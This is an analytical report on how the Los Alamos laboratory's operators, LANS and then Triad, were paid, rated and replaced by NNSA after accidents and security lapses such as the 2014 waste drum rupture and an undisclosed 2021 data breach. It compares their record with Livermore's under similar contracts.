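NNSA rated the laboratory's operations "unsatisfactory" for fiscal 2014 because of the drum and the slow restart of plutonium work, though it praised the laboratory's security in the same report (NNSA, 2014). It also declared a "first-degree" performance failure. LANS received $6.25 million out of a possible $63.4 million, according to newspaper reports such as the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015).

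The contract shows how NNSA arrived at that sum. The poor ratings cost LANS $21.8 million. The contracting officer then took the remaining $35.3 million of its fee for NNSA and DOE work, including the fixed part, under a clause that allows the government to withhold fee after a serious failure. LANS therefore earned no fee for that work that year. The $6.25 million was almost exactly the difference between the two maximum fees, so it was presumably the fee for work for outside customers.

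The National Nuclear Security Administration recorded these fees for NNSA and DOE work in the contract:

| Fiscal year | Maximum fee | Fee earned | Share earned | Event in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $73.3 million | $58.2 million | 79% | Police find classified documents in a trailer |
| 2008 | $73.3 million | $63.5 million | 87% | |
| 2009 | $73.3 million | $65.2 million | 89% | |
| 2010 | $77.8 million | $67.6 million | 87% | |
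| 2011 | $86.7 million | $76.2 million | 88% | Plutonium rods lined up |
| 2012 | $66.5 million | $51.6 million | 78% | |
| 2013 | $59.5 million | $51.9 million | 87% | Plutonium facility paused |
| 2014 | $57.2 million | $0 | 0% | Waste drum bursts |
| 2015 | $55.7 million | $38.0 million | 68% | Electrical explosion |
| 2016 | $61.3 million | $54.8 million | 89% | |

### The accidents of 2015 and 2017

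In early May 2015, less than five months after NNSA cut the fee, an electrical explosion injured nine workers doing routine maintenance at a substation in the laboratory's neutron science centre. One arrived at hospital in critical condition with burns and serious head injuries, according to Tabirian (2016), in *Los Alamos Lab Tripped Up by Another Hazardous Year*.

The explosion was an arc flash, in which current jumps through the air from a live conductor and releases intense heat and a blast. NNSA described the accident as the culmination of a "substantial negative trend in events" during the year. It also criticised how LANS planned and controlled hazardous work and complied with nuclear safety limits. DOE had separately sent the laboratory an enforcement letter about radioactive contamination at an experimental centre it used in Nevada.

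In June 2017 the laboratory sent small amounts of special nuclear material to other sites by commercial air cargo. Staff had packed the material for transport by road, and federal rules prohibited sending it by air. The shipment embarrassed LANS, but it cannot be why the company lost its contract, because NNSA had decided 18 months earlier to seek a new operator.

### Four strikes

LANS's basic term ended in September 2013. It could earn extra years through good appraisals until it had failed to do so four times, a limit Physics Today called "four strikes and you're out". An earned year that NNSA took back also counted as a strike. After the fourth strike, LANS could still serve out its remaining years.

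By the end of fiscal 2012, LANS had earned five extra years, enough to keep it at Los Alamos until September 2018. The last of them took some generosity. Both Los Alamos and Livermore had missed some of their targets that year, and NNSA granted them waivers, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 4*. NNSA then raised the standard, and LANS collected all four strikes within three appraisals:

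| Strike | Fiscal year judged | What NNSA did | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2013 | Refused a new year | LANS missed the new standard, 80 per cent of the fee in five areas of performance |
| 2 | 2014 | Refused a new year | Poor ratings, chiefly for operations |
| 3 | 2014 | Revoked a year already earned | The burst drum |
| 4 | 2015 | Refused a new year | LANS scored 49 for operations and needed 51 |

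The drum accounted for the third strike and much of the second. The first and fourth were narrower. In 2013 LANS earned 82 per cent of its at-risk fee, the part that depended on its performance, but falling short in one area was enough for a strike. Livermore also missed the standard that year.

For 2015, NNSA required a rating better than "satisfactory" in all six areas. In a memo to staff on 17 December, printed in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *LANL Contract Goes Out For Bid After 2017* (2015), McMillan said that LANS had missed another year. NNSA had rated two areas "excellent", two "very good" and one "good". The sixth, operations and infrastructure, was rated "satisfactory", with a score of 49, up from zero the year before.

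NNSA had a great deal of control over the result of this rule, even though it sounds automatic. The contract gave the agency's head the final say on the conditions for earning a year, and NNSA waived them once and changed the passing standard more than once. If NNSA had waived the 2013 result as it had the previous one, LANS would have had only three strikes at the end of 2015. After the drum accident, NNSA had much less reason to be generous. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *More WIPP Fallout* described the earlier extensions as "pro forma".

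NNSA never terminated the contract, though ExchangeMonitor later wrote that the agency had cancelled it. Revoking a year had moved the end date up to September 2017, but NNSA needed longer to choose a successor. It kept LANS on through fiscal 2018, as Kramer (2016) reported in *Los Alamos contract extended for another year*. LANS therefore worked the year it had lost as a punishment, and it left at the end of October 2018, more than four and a half years after the drum burst.

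LANS had also continued to work on the old waste. In September 2015 it received a temporary contract worth up to $309.8 million to clean up contamination and waste at the laboratory while DOE looked for a separate contractor.

Losing the remaining years of the contract still cost LANS much more than the fee cut. LANS could have stayed until September 2026. At the fee it earned in 2016, the eight years after it left would have brought in about $440 million, compared with the $57 million it lost for 2014.

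### What part security played

McMillan told staff in January 2016 that LANS had fallen short in 2015 in safety, management systems and cybersecurity. An attacker had broken into the laboratory's public web servers and obtained personal information. NNSA also found that the laboratory had supervised its guard force badly, which led to a "significant failure to safeguard firearms". But it judged that LANS continued to protect the site effectively overall, and that the laboratory had beaten its targets for scanning its classified and unclassified computers.

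LANS missed the 2015 standard by only two points, so a better score for cybersecurity might have prevented the fourth strike. Avoiding the electrical accident, or any other large fault in that category, might have done the same. Some of the management failings also concerned security indirectly. In November 2014 LANS lost its certification for tracking the cost and progress of large projects, partly because of overruns on a project to improve security at the plutonium facility.

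LANS had lost far less over earlier security failures. The 2006 trailer breach reduced its fee by about $6.6 million, roughly a ninth of the cut for the drum accident. LANS lost no contract years over the breach because it could not yet earn any.

### Whether the profit weakened care

Greg Mello, who had criticised the "big money" in the 2005 competition, saw a conflict of interest in the for-profit contract. The laboratory's director had to advise the government honestly on whether its nuclear weapons were safe and reliable, but he was also president of LANS and had a duty to earn money for its partners.

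Little evidence links the accidents directly to the pursuit of profit. Because the government paid the laboratory's costs, LANS had nothing to gain from buying cheaper cat litter. The accident board traced the use of the wrong litter to a misread instruction, though a company might still hurry dangerous work to meet a deadline that carried a bonus.

Livermore is the best comparison, because the University of California and Bechtel also led its operator under a nearly identical contract. In fiscal 2014, when LANS earned nothing for its NNSA work, Livermore's operator earned 87 per cent of its at-risk fee and an extra year on its contract, according to NNSA's *FY 2014 Performance Evaluation Report Fee Determination Letter Lawrence Livermore*. Livermore had no comparable accidents, which suggests that profit alone does not make an operator careless. But Los Alamos had an unusually difficult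 mix of work, including hazardous plutonium operations and the clean-up of old waste, so a contract that worked at Livermore might have failed there.

There is stronger evidence that the fee did not make LANS more careful. From fiscal 2007 to 2013, LANS earned about 85 per cent of the maximum, and its share never fell below 77 per cent. It earned its largest fee, $76.2 million, in the year the technicians lined up the plutonium rods. The fee was that large partly because Congress gave the laboratory much more money than the contract had assumed, which raised the maximum. NNSA imposed a heavy financial penalty on LANS over the drum, but the electrical accident followed within months.

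Tyler Przybylek, the former NNSA official who was the contract's chief author, had expected the fee to give the industrial partners a reason to overrule the scientists. If the scientists wanted to carry on in their old ways, the partners would insist on doing the job properly because their money and reputations were at risk. He told Physics Today that this "never came to pass". He also thought the large fee had made NNSA interfere more, because officials felt they had to justify paying it. If so, the fee may have led to closer supervision of LANS without making the laboratory safer.

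NNSA later reduced LANS's financial incentive. For fiscal 2017 and 2018, it raised the fixed share of LANS's maximum fee from 30 to 80 per cent and cut the share at risk from 70 to 20 per cent. It also lowered the maximum fee to about $44 million a year.

### What LANS inherited

LANS took over a laboratory with sixty years of habits, buildings and waste, including the Cold War nitrate salts in the drum. NNSA's *LANS Prime Contract* (2009) made LANS responsible from its first day for the university's existing subcontracts, permits and regulatory agreements. LANS also had to offer jobs to nearly all the staff.

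Robert Kuckuck, the last director under the university's own contract, thought the industrial partners had not sent their best people. He said those who came saw Los Alamos as a problem to fix rather than a place to build a career. Another former official, speaking anonymously, said the laboratory's staff soon realised that "they could wait all these industry guys out", because Bechtel rotated its managers. He attributed Livermore's better record to a different culture, which had always centred on building things and running projects. All three former officials had been involved in the old or new arrangements and had reputations to protect, but they agreed that the industrial managers failed to change how the laboratory worked.

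LANS inherited the dangerous waste from the university, but packing it with a wheat-based absorbent was a new mistake that cannot be blamed on the university's old practices. LANS had also been in charge for more than seven years when the drum burst. Old habits are a more plausible explanation for the weaknesses in criticality safety, although the government had hired LANS and raised the fee to change those habits.

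DOE accepted that dealing with the old waste was too much to combine with running the laboratory. After the accident it removed the clean-up from the laboratory's main contract, and a separate company took it over in April 2018 under a ten-year deal worth nearly $1.4 billion. LANS's successor would therefore take on the plutonium facility and its staff, but not the packing of the Cold War waste.

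## The Triad contract of 2018 and the record since

On 8 June 2018 NNSA chose Triad National Security to replace LANS, which was losing the Los Alamos contract mainly because of safety accidents. Triad took over on 1 November. One of its three partners was the University of California (UC), the laboratory's original operator and a partner in LANS. NNSA marked Triad down heavily in its first year and has rated it "Very Good" in most years since, but the ratings are a weak measure of security because they cover so much else.

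### Four bids and familiar bidders

In summer 2017 NNSA published a draft request for bids that offered a fee of up to $30 million a year. Companies objected, and the final version in October raised the limit to about $50 million, as ExchangeMonitor reported. Four teams bid:

- Triad, made up of UC, Texas A&M University and Battelle, a nonprofit research organisation
- Bechtel and Purdue University
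- Jacobs and BWX Technologies
- the University of Texas, reportedly with Boeing as its main industrial partner

Three of these bids included a partner from LANS, the operator that NNSA was replacing. The engineering company AECOM was the only LANS partner that did not bid. The University of Texas had been on the losing side in 2005, so every team in 2018 included at least one organisation from the previous competition. Few organisations have the experience to run a nuclear weapons laboratory, and bidding is expensive. The University of Texas system approved about $4.5 million for its bid.

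The losing teams had ten days to protest after NNSA explained its decision to them, and none did. Los Alamos therefore avoided the kind of dispute that had delayed the new operator at Y-12 and Pantex by more than a year. But, as in 2005, NNSA did not publicly explain its choice. It had still not said why it preferred Triad a month after the award, according to Leone (2018), in *Triad Appears to Lock Up Los Alamos Contract, With No Protests Filed*.

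ExchangeMonitor attributed the change of operator to NNSA's wish for better safety and management. The contract has a similar emphasis. It lists seven kinds of evidence that NNSA may use to judge Triad's leadership, including improvement in the laboratory's organisational and safety culture. Only one of the seven mentions security, along with effectiveness, efficiency and safety.

### UC on both sides

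In 2005, the government wanted industrial partners to help run the laboratory because it thought the University of California (UC) managed it badly. In 2018, it replaced the operator made up of UC, Bechtel, BWX Technologies and AECOM with Triad, which included UC but none of the other three.

UC also bears responsibility for Triad's performance. The laboratory's first director under Triad, Thomas Mason, came from Battelle, but the contract names UC's vice president for national laboratories as the corporate official accountable for Triad's performance. NNSA had required UC to create a similar post after the hard drives went missing in 2000. Each of the three partners guarantees all of Triad's performance, so the government could pursue UC for a failure by Battelle.

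The record under Triad therefore cannot show whether Los Alamos would be more secure without UC. It is slightly better evidence on whether the laboratory needed the industrial companies, but the partners, contract terms and senior managers all changed at once.

After the award, a UC executive said that dropping the profit-seeking mindset had been key to the university's place on the winning team, according to Defense Daily's *Returning Nuke Weapons Lab to Non-Profit Structure Key in Big Contract Win*. The executive had an obvious interest in blaming the companies in the previous arrangement for its problems. But NNSA had also lost faith in large fees, since it had already cut what LANS could earn and had initially proposed offering the next operator even less.

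### A smaller fee with more of it at risk

Triad's contract differs from that of LANS in its partners, its fee and the way NNSA can extend it:

| | LANS | Triad |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | UC and three companies | UC, Battelle and Texas A&M, all nonprofit |
| Maximum yearly fee for NNSA and DOE work | $73.3 million at first; about $44 million in 2017 and 2018 | $44.6 million for the first full year, rising by about 2.2 per cent a year |
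| Share of that fee at risk | 70 per cent at first; 20 per cent in 2017 and 2018 | 56 per cent |
| Fee for outside customers' work | 2.5 per cent of the cost | At most 1 per cent of the cost |
| Basic term | Seven years and four months | Five years |
| Possible extra years | Up to 13, earned through good ratings | Five one-year options, which NNSA may take up or decline |

Triad's maximum fee is much lower than the one LANS won in 2005, but almost the same as what LANS could earn in its last two years. The larger difference is that more of Triad's fee depends on performance. Triad, a nonprofit, began with $25 million at risk, while a disastrous rating could have cost LANS, the for-profit operator it replaced, about $9 million a year at the end of its contract.

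Triad's arrangement allows some profit. Its team includes companies such as Fluor and Huntington Ingalls, which work as subcontractors. These companies have to share Triad's fee and cannot charge a separate profit, with some exceptions, chiefly for small businesses and work priced by competition.

Under LANS, the fee rose as the laboratory's budget grew. NNSA set Triad's fee in advance for all ten years and does not have to raise it when the budget grows.

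Another clause discourages Triad from rotating its managers, as critics said Bechtel had done. If Triad moves a designated key manager within three years without NNSA's approval, it forfeits three years of the pay that the government would have reimbursed for that job. NNSA initially limited this pay to $487,000 a year, so one unapproved move could cost Triad nearly $1.5 million. Triad lost less than that in 2021 for its faults in security, safety, computing and construction combined.

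The options give NNSA more freedom than the old award-term scheme did, because Triad has no right to an extra year however well it scores. NNSA must consider Triad's overall performance, but NNSA alone decides whether to grant the extra year.

### Ratings and fees since 2019

NNSA does not rate security separately but as part of the "Mission Enablement" goal. The table gives Triad's results, starting with the eleven months covered by NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report (PER)* (2019):

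| Fiscal year | Overall rating | Goal that includes security | Award fee earned | Main security and computing faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Good | Satisfactory, 50% | About $15 million (65%) | Most security incidents in three years |
| 2020 | Very Good | Very Good, 80% | About $22.4 million (88%) | Improper access controls; slow response to computer weaknesses |
| 2021 | Very Good | Very Good, 82% | $22.8 million (87%) | Undisclosed data breach; unapproved test of a network |
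| 2025 | Very Good | Very Good, 85% | About $25.2 million (89%) | Late notice of drone incursions and of an impaired security officer |

The fees for 2020 and 2025 are calculated from the score and the money assigned to each goal. For 2019, Exchange Monitor put Triad's total fee, including the fixed fee and the fee for outside work, at $35.8 million out of a possible $43.5 million. By 2021 the total had risen to $46.7 million, according to NNSA's *FY 2021 Performance Evaluation Summary* (2022).

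The table leaves out 2022 to 2024. In 2022 Triad scored 80 per cent for the goal that includes security and earned 87 per cent of its award fee, according to NNSA's *FY 2022 Performance Evaluation Summary* (2023). NNSA's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2023 Performance Evaluation Summary* gives Triad an overall score of 89 per cent.

### More incidents in the first year

DOE sorts security incidents into Category A, the more significant, and Category B. In 2019 the laboratory's combined total was its highest in three years, and in several months the number was well above historical levels. The other two years were the last two under LANS, so by this measure security worsened when the operator changed.

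NNSA did not publish the number of incidents or describe them. Triad was running a campaign to teach employees about security, which may have led them to report more incidents. The laboratory was also hiring staff to make plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, and more people handling secrets would probably lead to more accidental breaches. NNSA was still worried because many of the incidents could have been more severe.

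The low score of 50 per cent mostly reflected other problems, such as poor control of subcontractors and injuries to workers. In the same report, NNSA praised the laboratory's guards and physical security and said a recent review had validated both. It did not name the reviewers. NNSA also noted that Triad was slow to notify officials when government property went missing, which could delay an investigation.

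In 2020 Triad discovered past cases of improper access controls and "inappropriate activities within secure areas". NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report (PER)* (2020) treats these cases as isolated. Triad also had new problems with access controls, including a near miss at one of the laboratory's technical areas, and its managers responded immediately.

The guards at Los Alamos work for a subcontractor, an arrangement that NNSA also used briefly at Y-12 after the 2012 intrusion. Triad completed a new agreement with the guards' union that was meant to bring five years of stability. But even though the subcontractor answers to Triad, it prepared the cost analysis late, and DOE had to keep backup resources on hold for an extended period.

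### The data breach Triad did not disclose

The most troubling entry in the record is from 2021, when Triad ran a website on Amazon's cloud service without the required federal authorisation, had a data breach and did not disclose it. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report (PER)* (2021) does not state what data the breach exposed, who obtained it or whether any of it was sensitive.

Triad had also hired a subcontractor that, without federal approval, tested a computer network's defences by trying to break into it. Such tests are useful, but federal overseers who do not know about one may mistake it for a real attack, or it may damage a system that nobody agreed to put at risk.

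NNSA had criticised Triad the year before for being reluctant to deal promptly with computer weaknesses that outsiders had found. In 2020 Triad missed 13 of the 67 targets for cybersecurity and information technology, only three of which concerned cybersecurity. In 2021 it missed seven of 63.

NNSA relies on Triad to report its own faults, so a hidden breach is worse than a missed target. Yet Triad's score for the goal that includes cybersecurity rose from 80 to 82 per cent that year. Triad lost $1.4 million for all its faults under that goal, about 3 per cent of its total fee.

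The latest evaluation is more favourable. In 2025 Triad exceeded expectations in all four areas of cybersecurity that NNSA chose to assess, and passed a formal inspection of its computer defences. However, it was late getting some systems' security plans approved, which NNSA attributed to too many competing priorities.

### Late warnings in 2025

NNSA also called the laboratory's wider security programme "robust and effective" in 2025. Triad had identified 179 ways to make security cheaper or better and had carried out 34 of them.

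One change cut the number of employees in the Human Reliability Program, which DOE uses to screen and monitor people in its most sensitive jobs, by 20 per cent. Triad and the field office want to concentrate on the jobs that matter most, and think they can eventually halve participation. That would strengthen security if the programme had been wasting effort on people with little access, but weaken it if some of those removed could still reach plutonium or important secrets. NNSA counted the cut as an improvement without publishing evidence on this point.

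The same report criticised Triad for telling NNSA's field office too late about drone incursions and an impaired security officer. The field office cannot judge whether the response to a drone was adequate, or warn other sites, until it knows about the incursion. Los Alamos had been the first NNSA site to run a counter-drone programme, so the delay did not come from inattention to the threat.

NNSA recorded these late warnings under "Mission Leadership", a goal for which it rated Triad "Excellent" and paid 93 per cent of the available fee. Triad lost about $300,000 of that fee for all its faults under the goal.

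### The plutonium facility and a spill in Seattle

NNSA had changed the operator mainly to improve safety, but Triad's first year went badly for safety too. In May 2019 a Triad subcontractor in Seattle broke open a sealed source of caesium-137, a radioactive material used in medical and research equipment. The team was removing the source for a programme that collects such material to prevent theft.

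The release contaminated a building used by the University of Washington. NNSA blamed Triad for choosing and supervising the subcontractor badly and for being slow to take responsibility. It paid only 25 per cent of the fee for Triad's work on global nuclear security, a cut of about $2.6 million. The clean-up took until fiscal 2021 and cost millions of dollars. NNSA delayed projects to secure other radioactive sources to help pay for it.

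Subcontractors had also been involved in the 2006 trailer breach and the 2014 waste drum rupture. Subcontracted work remained hard to control after the main operator changed.

In 2019, NNSA wrote that Triad had not shown it could learn from mistakes at Los Alamos. The repeated accidents there included lids blowing off 55-gallon drums, five years after a burst drum had closed the waste repository. Workers had also ignored low-oxygen alarms and cut into electrical conduits.

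In fiscal 2021, a water bath overflowed in the plutonium facility's vault, and water from another system spilled into the ventilation. The second accident affected the facility's work for several months. NNSA blamed many of the year's accidents on workers who did not follow procedures and managers who had grown used to worn equipment.

By 2025 the facility was making plutonium pits for the stockpile. Triad had delivered the first one almost three months early and had restored a method of recycling plutonium that the laboratory lost in 2013. Workers still broke procedures and tore the gloves they use to handle plutonium inside sealed boxes, and NNSA said problems with planning and carrying out work there were increasing. Triad's record is better than that of LANS in 2014, but the complaints about ignored procedures are much the same.

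### What a "Very Good" is worth

The ratings are useful for finding particular faults, such as the undisclosed breach, but much less useful for comparing security between years or operators, because NNSA combines security with so many other things. Triad scored poorly in 2019 although its guards were well regarded, and it scored well in 2021 despite a breach it had not disclosed.

The goal that includes security also determines less of Triad's award fee than it used to. It accounted for 30 per cent of the fee from 2019 to 2022 and 15 per cent in 2025, partly because NNSA had moved construction into a separate goal. The security programme was one of seven areas that NNSA assessed for that 15 per cent. If NNSA had weighted them equally, security would have accounted for about 2 per cent of the award fee, or $610,000.

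LANS and the operator of Y-12 both earned high ratings in the last full fiscal year before their worst failures. Triad's run of scores between 87 and 89 per cent is therefore weak evidence that it has solved the laboratory's problems.

NNSA also bases its ratings partly on information from Triad's contractor assurance system. In 2019 a team of peers called Triad and NNSA's joint governance of the laboratory "best-in-class". But in 2025 NNSA found that Triad's efforts to improve the assurance system had not consistently produced information it could rely on. The system was still unfinished seventeen years after a federal official, under the previous operator, predicted that it would be ready in three or four.

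NNSA blacked out parts of the published evaluations, including some passages on nuclear material and computers. It has good reason to hide weaknesses that an attacker could use, but the redactions also keep the public from telling serious problems from minor ones. For 2021, NNSA at first released only a summary of about three pages for each site, a decision that Nuclear Watch New Mexico condemned in *NNSA Whitewashes LANL Performance, Hides Information from Taxpayers*. The full 2021 report on Triad covers the undisclosed breach in one sentence.

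### Five option years at once

In 2022, about a year before the basic term of Triad's contract ended, NNSA exercised all five option years at once, without waiting to see how Triad performed in each. It said it had considered Triad's performance and the current price, according to GovConWire. By then it had published ratings for only three full years, one of them poor.

Defense Daily reported that the extension was the third of this kind for a weapons site that year, and that NNSA wanted to move its operators towards five-year contracts with five-year extensions. The decision was therefore not a special reward for Triad, although Los Alamos National Laboratory told staff that the extension recognized its progress since 2018. The laboratory's management also welcomed the stability.

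Stability is valuable at a site where critics blamed earlier failures partly on management turnover. But with separate options, NNSA could have threatened to withhold a year from Triad after each bad rating, and it gave up that threat until 2028. NNSA can still cut the fee or terminate the contract, but Triad may not expect termination, because NNSA did not terminate LANS's contract even after the drum burst.

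In July 2026 the Department of Energy listed Triad's contract as ending on 31 October 2028, the latest date its existing terms allow. Before then NNSA must hold another competition or extend the contract without one, as it did at Sandia. The last competition took about a year from the final request for bids to the handover. On the same timetable, NNSA would need to publish its next final request by about October 2027. It also plans to award the Y-12 contract that year.

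## What stays the same when the operator changes

When Triad replaced LANS at Los Alamos on 1 November 2018, nearly all the employees kept their jobs. Under NNSA's *Contract No. 89233218CNA000001*, Triad took over LANS's subcontracts, leases, permits and lawsuits. The laboratory's management systems and procedures stayed in force until Triad dealt with them, and some changes needed NNSA's approval first. A custodian of classified disks could therefore have worked that morning in the same vault, with the same sign-out sheet and supervisor, as the day before.

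NNSA wanted this continuity because it needed to keep people who understood the weapons. But continuity also limits how much a new operator can improve, at least in its first years.

### Keeping the staff

NNSA's *LANS Contract DE-AC52-06NA25396* (2017) gives the terms on which LANS hired the laboratory's staff in 2006. LANS had to offer a job to every employee in good standing who had a career or fixed-term appointment, provided there was money to pay them. It had to keep their base salaries and give them pay and benefits worth about the same as before. It did not have to rehire people who chose to retire from UC, holders of key posts, or senior managers who reported directly to the old director. LANS could therefore choose freely only for the top two layers of management at the handover, though afterwards it could decide whom to keep.

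In 2017, NNSA required the next operator of Los Alamos to deliver "organizational culture change". Leone (2018), in *LANL Contract Competitors Await Debrief Next Week*, explained that this meant a better balance between the laboratory's research and its production of plutonium pits. One commenter on the request for bids thought NNSA was "setting up for a big layoff" and wanted it to forbid layoffs during the contract's first term. NNSA answered that its staffing terms were meant to keep the laboratory running without interruption.

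The big layoff at Los Alamos did not come with the handover to Triad. Triad sent out 10,200 job offers in September 2018, according to *Triad Still on Track to Take Over Los Alamos on Nov. 1* (Leone, 2018). "We have to hire all of the Los Alamos National Lab staff," its president, Thomas Mason, told the University of California's regents. Staff had little financial reason to refuse, because LANS's contract ruled out severance pay for anyone the next operator offered a job. Triad therefore had to change the laboratory's culture with almost the same people.

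NNSA has since offered a weaker guarantee at Pantex. Under *Section J, Appendix S Human Resources*, part of NNSA's request for bids to run the site, the new operator decided which positions it needed, and qualified existing employees then had first refusal of them. An operator can reorganise more freely under this arrangement, but experienced staff have more reason to look for other work before the handover.

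### The pension choice

UC's employees belonged to the university's own pension plan, which LANS could not join. Before 1 June 2006 they had three main options:

| Choice | Job with LANS | Pension already earned | Pension from LANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer with past service | LANS had to offer one | Moved to a LANS plan | Plan One, which counted past service and used UC's rules on retirement age |
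| Transfer, leaving past service with UC | LANS had to offer one | Stayed with UC | Plan Two, which counted past service towards eligibility but not towards the amount |
| Retire from UC | LANS could offer one but did not have to | Paid by UC | Plan Two if rehired, with no credit for past service |

Plan One was similar to the old pension but not identical. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *TCP1 FAQs* told staff that UC's plan, as a public one, had features that private pension law did not allow LANS to copy. It added that operators elsewhere had not made significant changes for long-serving employees after similar handovers. Even so, employees near retirement had to choose before LANS took over the laboratory. UC divided its pension obligations in the same way when it gave up Livermore in 2007.

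Employees had probably begun leaving much earlier because they expected a change. By early April 2003, before DOE had announced the competition, more Los Alamos employees had applied to retire than had retired in all of 2002, though the purchasing scandal may have prompted some of them. In 2018 Mason said that attrition did not look significant, but he was speaking five weeks before the handover and gave no figure.

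According to the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013), the contracts of 2006 and 2007 cost significantly more than the old ones because of pension obligations as well as higher fees. At Los Alamos the operator also had to start paying New Mexico's taxes, so critics were wrong to blame the whole increase on profit.

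### New directors and familiar managers

Both new operators brought in a director who had already run another national laboratory. Michael Anastasio, who led LANS's bid, came from Livermore, another UC weapons laboratory, where he had worked on national security for more than two decades. Mason, a Battelle employee, was more of an outsider. He had run Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which has had no defence mission since the Second World War.

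*Triad Takes Over at Los Alamos* (Leone 2018) reports that Charles McMillan led Los Alamos for most of LANS's time there and that Terry Wallace became interim director in January 2018. According to the Los Alamos Daily Post, Wallace told staff and the public that the change of operator would bring new parent companies but that the laboratory's mission would stay the same.

Turnover below the directors is harder to judge. On his first day, Anastasio put new leaders in charge of every part of the troubled division he split in two, but they may have come from inside the lab. In 2018 a few managers went back to LANS's parent companies. McMillan had also allowed employees, with approval, to join rival bidders or help write their proposals, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *LANL Director*. Even a team with no connection to LANS could therefore have offered NNSA some of the lab's existing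 managers.

### Rare skills and old habits

The United States no longer tests nuclear weapons by exploding them, so scientists cannot check much of their work by experiment. They depend on old test results and on colleagues who remember how a weapon's design came about. An operator that dismissed those colleagues could not hire equivalent people from ordinary industry. Experienced staff also help with security, since a custodian who has worked in a vault for ten years may notice a misplaced box. A replacement without a clearance cannot see what is inside it.

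The trailer breach of 2006, in which a worker took classified documents home, arose from an effort to preserve this kind of knowledge. The worker was archiving old technical papers for a project that began under UC. She had first come to the laboratory as a student in 2001. LANS inherited the project, the vault and the worker when it became the operator.

Anastasio told Congress that many of the laboratory's past problems were "never fully rectified". After an incident, individual parts of the laboratory had made their own corrections, which other parts did not necessarily adopt. He thought decades of secrecy had divided Los Alamos into separate organisations, each with its own way of working. This would explain how UC could respond to one loss after another and still leave similar weaknesses elsewhere.

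LANS had planned to spend its first year writing common procedures. Police found the documents in the fifth month of that year, when many of the old procedures were still in use. A new operator cannot safely throw out every local rule on its first day, because staff would not know how to store a weapon part or open a vault. Until it replaces those rules, it is responsible for security arrangements it did not design and may not fully understand.

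Some faults last much longer than a year. Inspectors criticised the storage of large classified weapon parts at Los Alamos under both UC and LANS. Correcting a fault like that takes money, building work and federal approval, which a new operator doesn't automatically bring.

### Livermore before and after its own handover

A 2004 law required DOE to seek bids for Livermore as well as Los Alamos. On 1 October 2007 Livermore passed from UC to Lawrence Livermore National Security, a partnership of the same four organisations that made up LANS, plus Battelle. In April 2008 DOE's independent inspectors staged a mock terrorist attack on a sensitive building there. According to GAO, they gave the laboratory the lowest possible ratings for its guards' performance and for the physical protection of classified material. They also found problems with sensors, alarms and security management.

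The neglect of testing at Livermore probably began under UC and continued under its successor. The guards did well in an exercise in December 2006, when UC was in charge, but poorly in the next one 16 months later, after its successor had taken over. UC ran the laboratory for more than half of the time between the two exercises. During those 16 months, the laboratory did not hold a full test of its guards or try out the equipment on which its defence depended. Livermore and NNSA officials acknowledged that the lack of testing contributed significantly to the poor result. Preparing for the handover may also have distracted managers, although GAO did not report this as a cause.

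Livermore's security had also changed greatly while UC was the only operator. In 1999 inspectors found significant weaknesses in the lab's defences against an attack on its most dangerous nuclear material. UC had corrected most of them by 2002, and the improvement seems to have lasted until 2006.

Reviewers found shortcomings in Livermore's assessments of its own security in fiscal years 1999, 2000 and 2002, under UC, and again in 2008, after the new partnership took over.

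The federal overseers stayed as well. NNSA's office at Livermore had given the laboratory's security a perfect score six months before the mock attack, at about the time of the handover. The inspectors concluded that the office's survey was not comprehensive and that its ratings did not match what its own staff had observed. By September 2008 the office was rebuilding its survey programme and retraining its security staff. A new operator could not have corrected this fault, because the office belonged to the government.

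### Morale and the quarrel with NNSA

After the changes of 2006 and 2007, current and former employees complained that morale and the quality of science were falling, and many blamed the new operators. Congress asked for a study, and a National Research Council panel visited Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The panel held public sessions at the first two without managers present.

The panel found staff frustrated but strongly committed to their work. Those who spoke of low morale were mainly describing the time of the handovers, or the layoffs that followed at Livermore. The panel thought the laboratories could fix some of the bureaucracy staff complained about, and that the rest came from above them. It did not trace the bureaucracy to the operators or their contracts.

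Some employees were angrier than this suggests. A senior scientist at Los Alamos told the panel that he needed three or four signatures to take his laptop home, and wrote, "We are drowning in paperwork and regulations." He knew of three world-class scientists in his group alone who had left. An employee with more than thirty years at Livermore said efficiency had fallen by at least half over two decades, and had fallen faster after the change of operator. The employee blamed both DOE and the new company.

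The National Research Council panel's reasons for clearing the operators are not entirely convincing. The panel reported that neither employees nor managers could say where the burdensome procedures had come from, but this does not rule out the operators as the source. It also decided that the pursuit of fees had not displaced the public interest after discussing incentives with the three laboratory directors, who were unlikely to say that it had.

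Sandia is better evidence for the panel's view. Its operator did not change in 2006 or 2007, yet the panel found distrust and rigid procedures there too. It called NNSA's relationship with all three laboratories "broken". It said the security, safety and business failures at Los Alamos had destroyed federal officials' trust, and that they responded by supervising all three laboratories in more detail. Staff then became more cautious, and some avoided experiments because getting approval took so much effort.

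The field offices at Los Alamos and Livermore were staffed mainly to check compliance, which the panel took as another sign of distrust. The panel was probably right that a new operator had not repaired relations with NNSA. But it also advised that safety no longer needed special attention, and that judgment looked overconfident a year later, when the waste drum from Los Alamos burst.

### What so few cases can show

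Security failures have occurred under every type of operator that the government has tried:

| Type of operator | Example |
|---|---|
| A university | Hard drives missing at Los Alamos in 2000 |
| Industrial companies | A classified disk reported missing at Sandia in 2004; the intrusion at Y-12 in 2012 |
| A for-profit partnership including a university | The failed guard test at Livermore in 2008 |
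| A nonprofit partnership | The undisclosed data breach at Los Alamos in 2021 |

These examples show that industrial management does not by itself prevent lapses. They cannot show which type of operator has the fewest lapses, because the table lists only failures that became public, and those failures vary widely in seriousness. A missing floppy disk at Sandia is weaker evidence about its operator than the months of neglected repairs at Y-12.

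From late 2007 until 2018, nearly the same partners ran Los Alamos and Livermore under similar contracts. But Livermore avoided accidents like those that led to LANS losing its Los Alamos contract, so the type of operator alone cannot explain the accidents.

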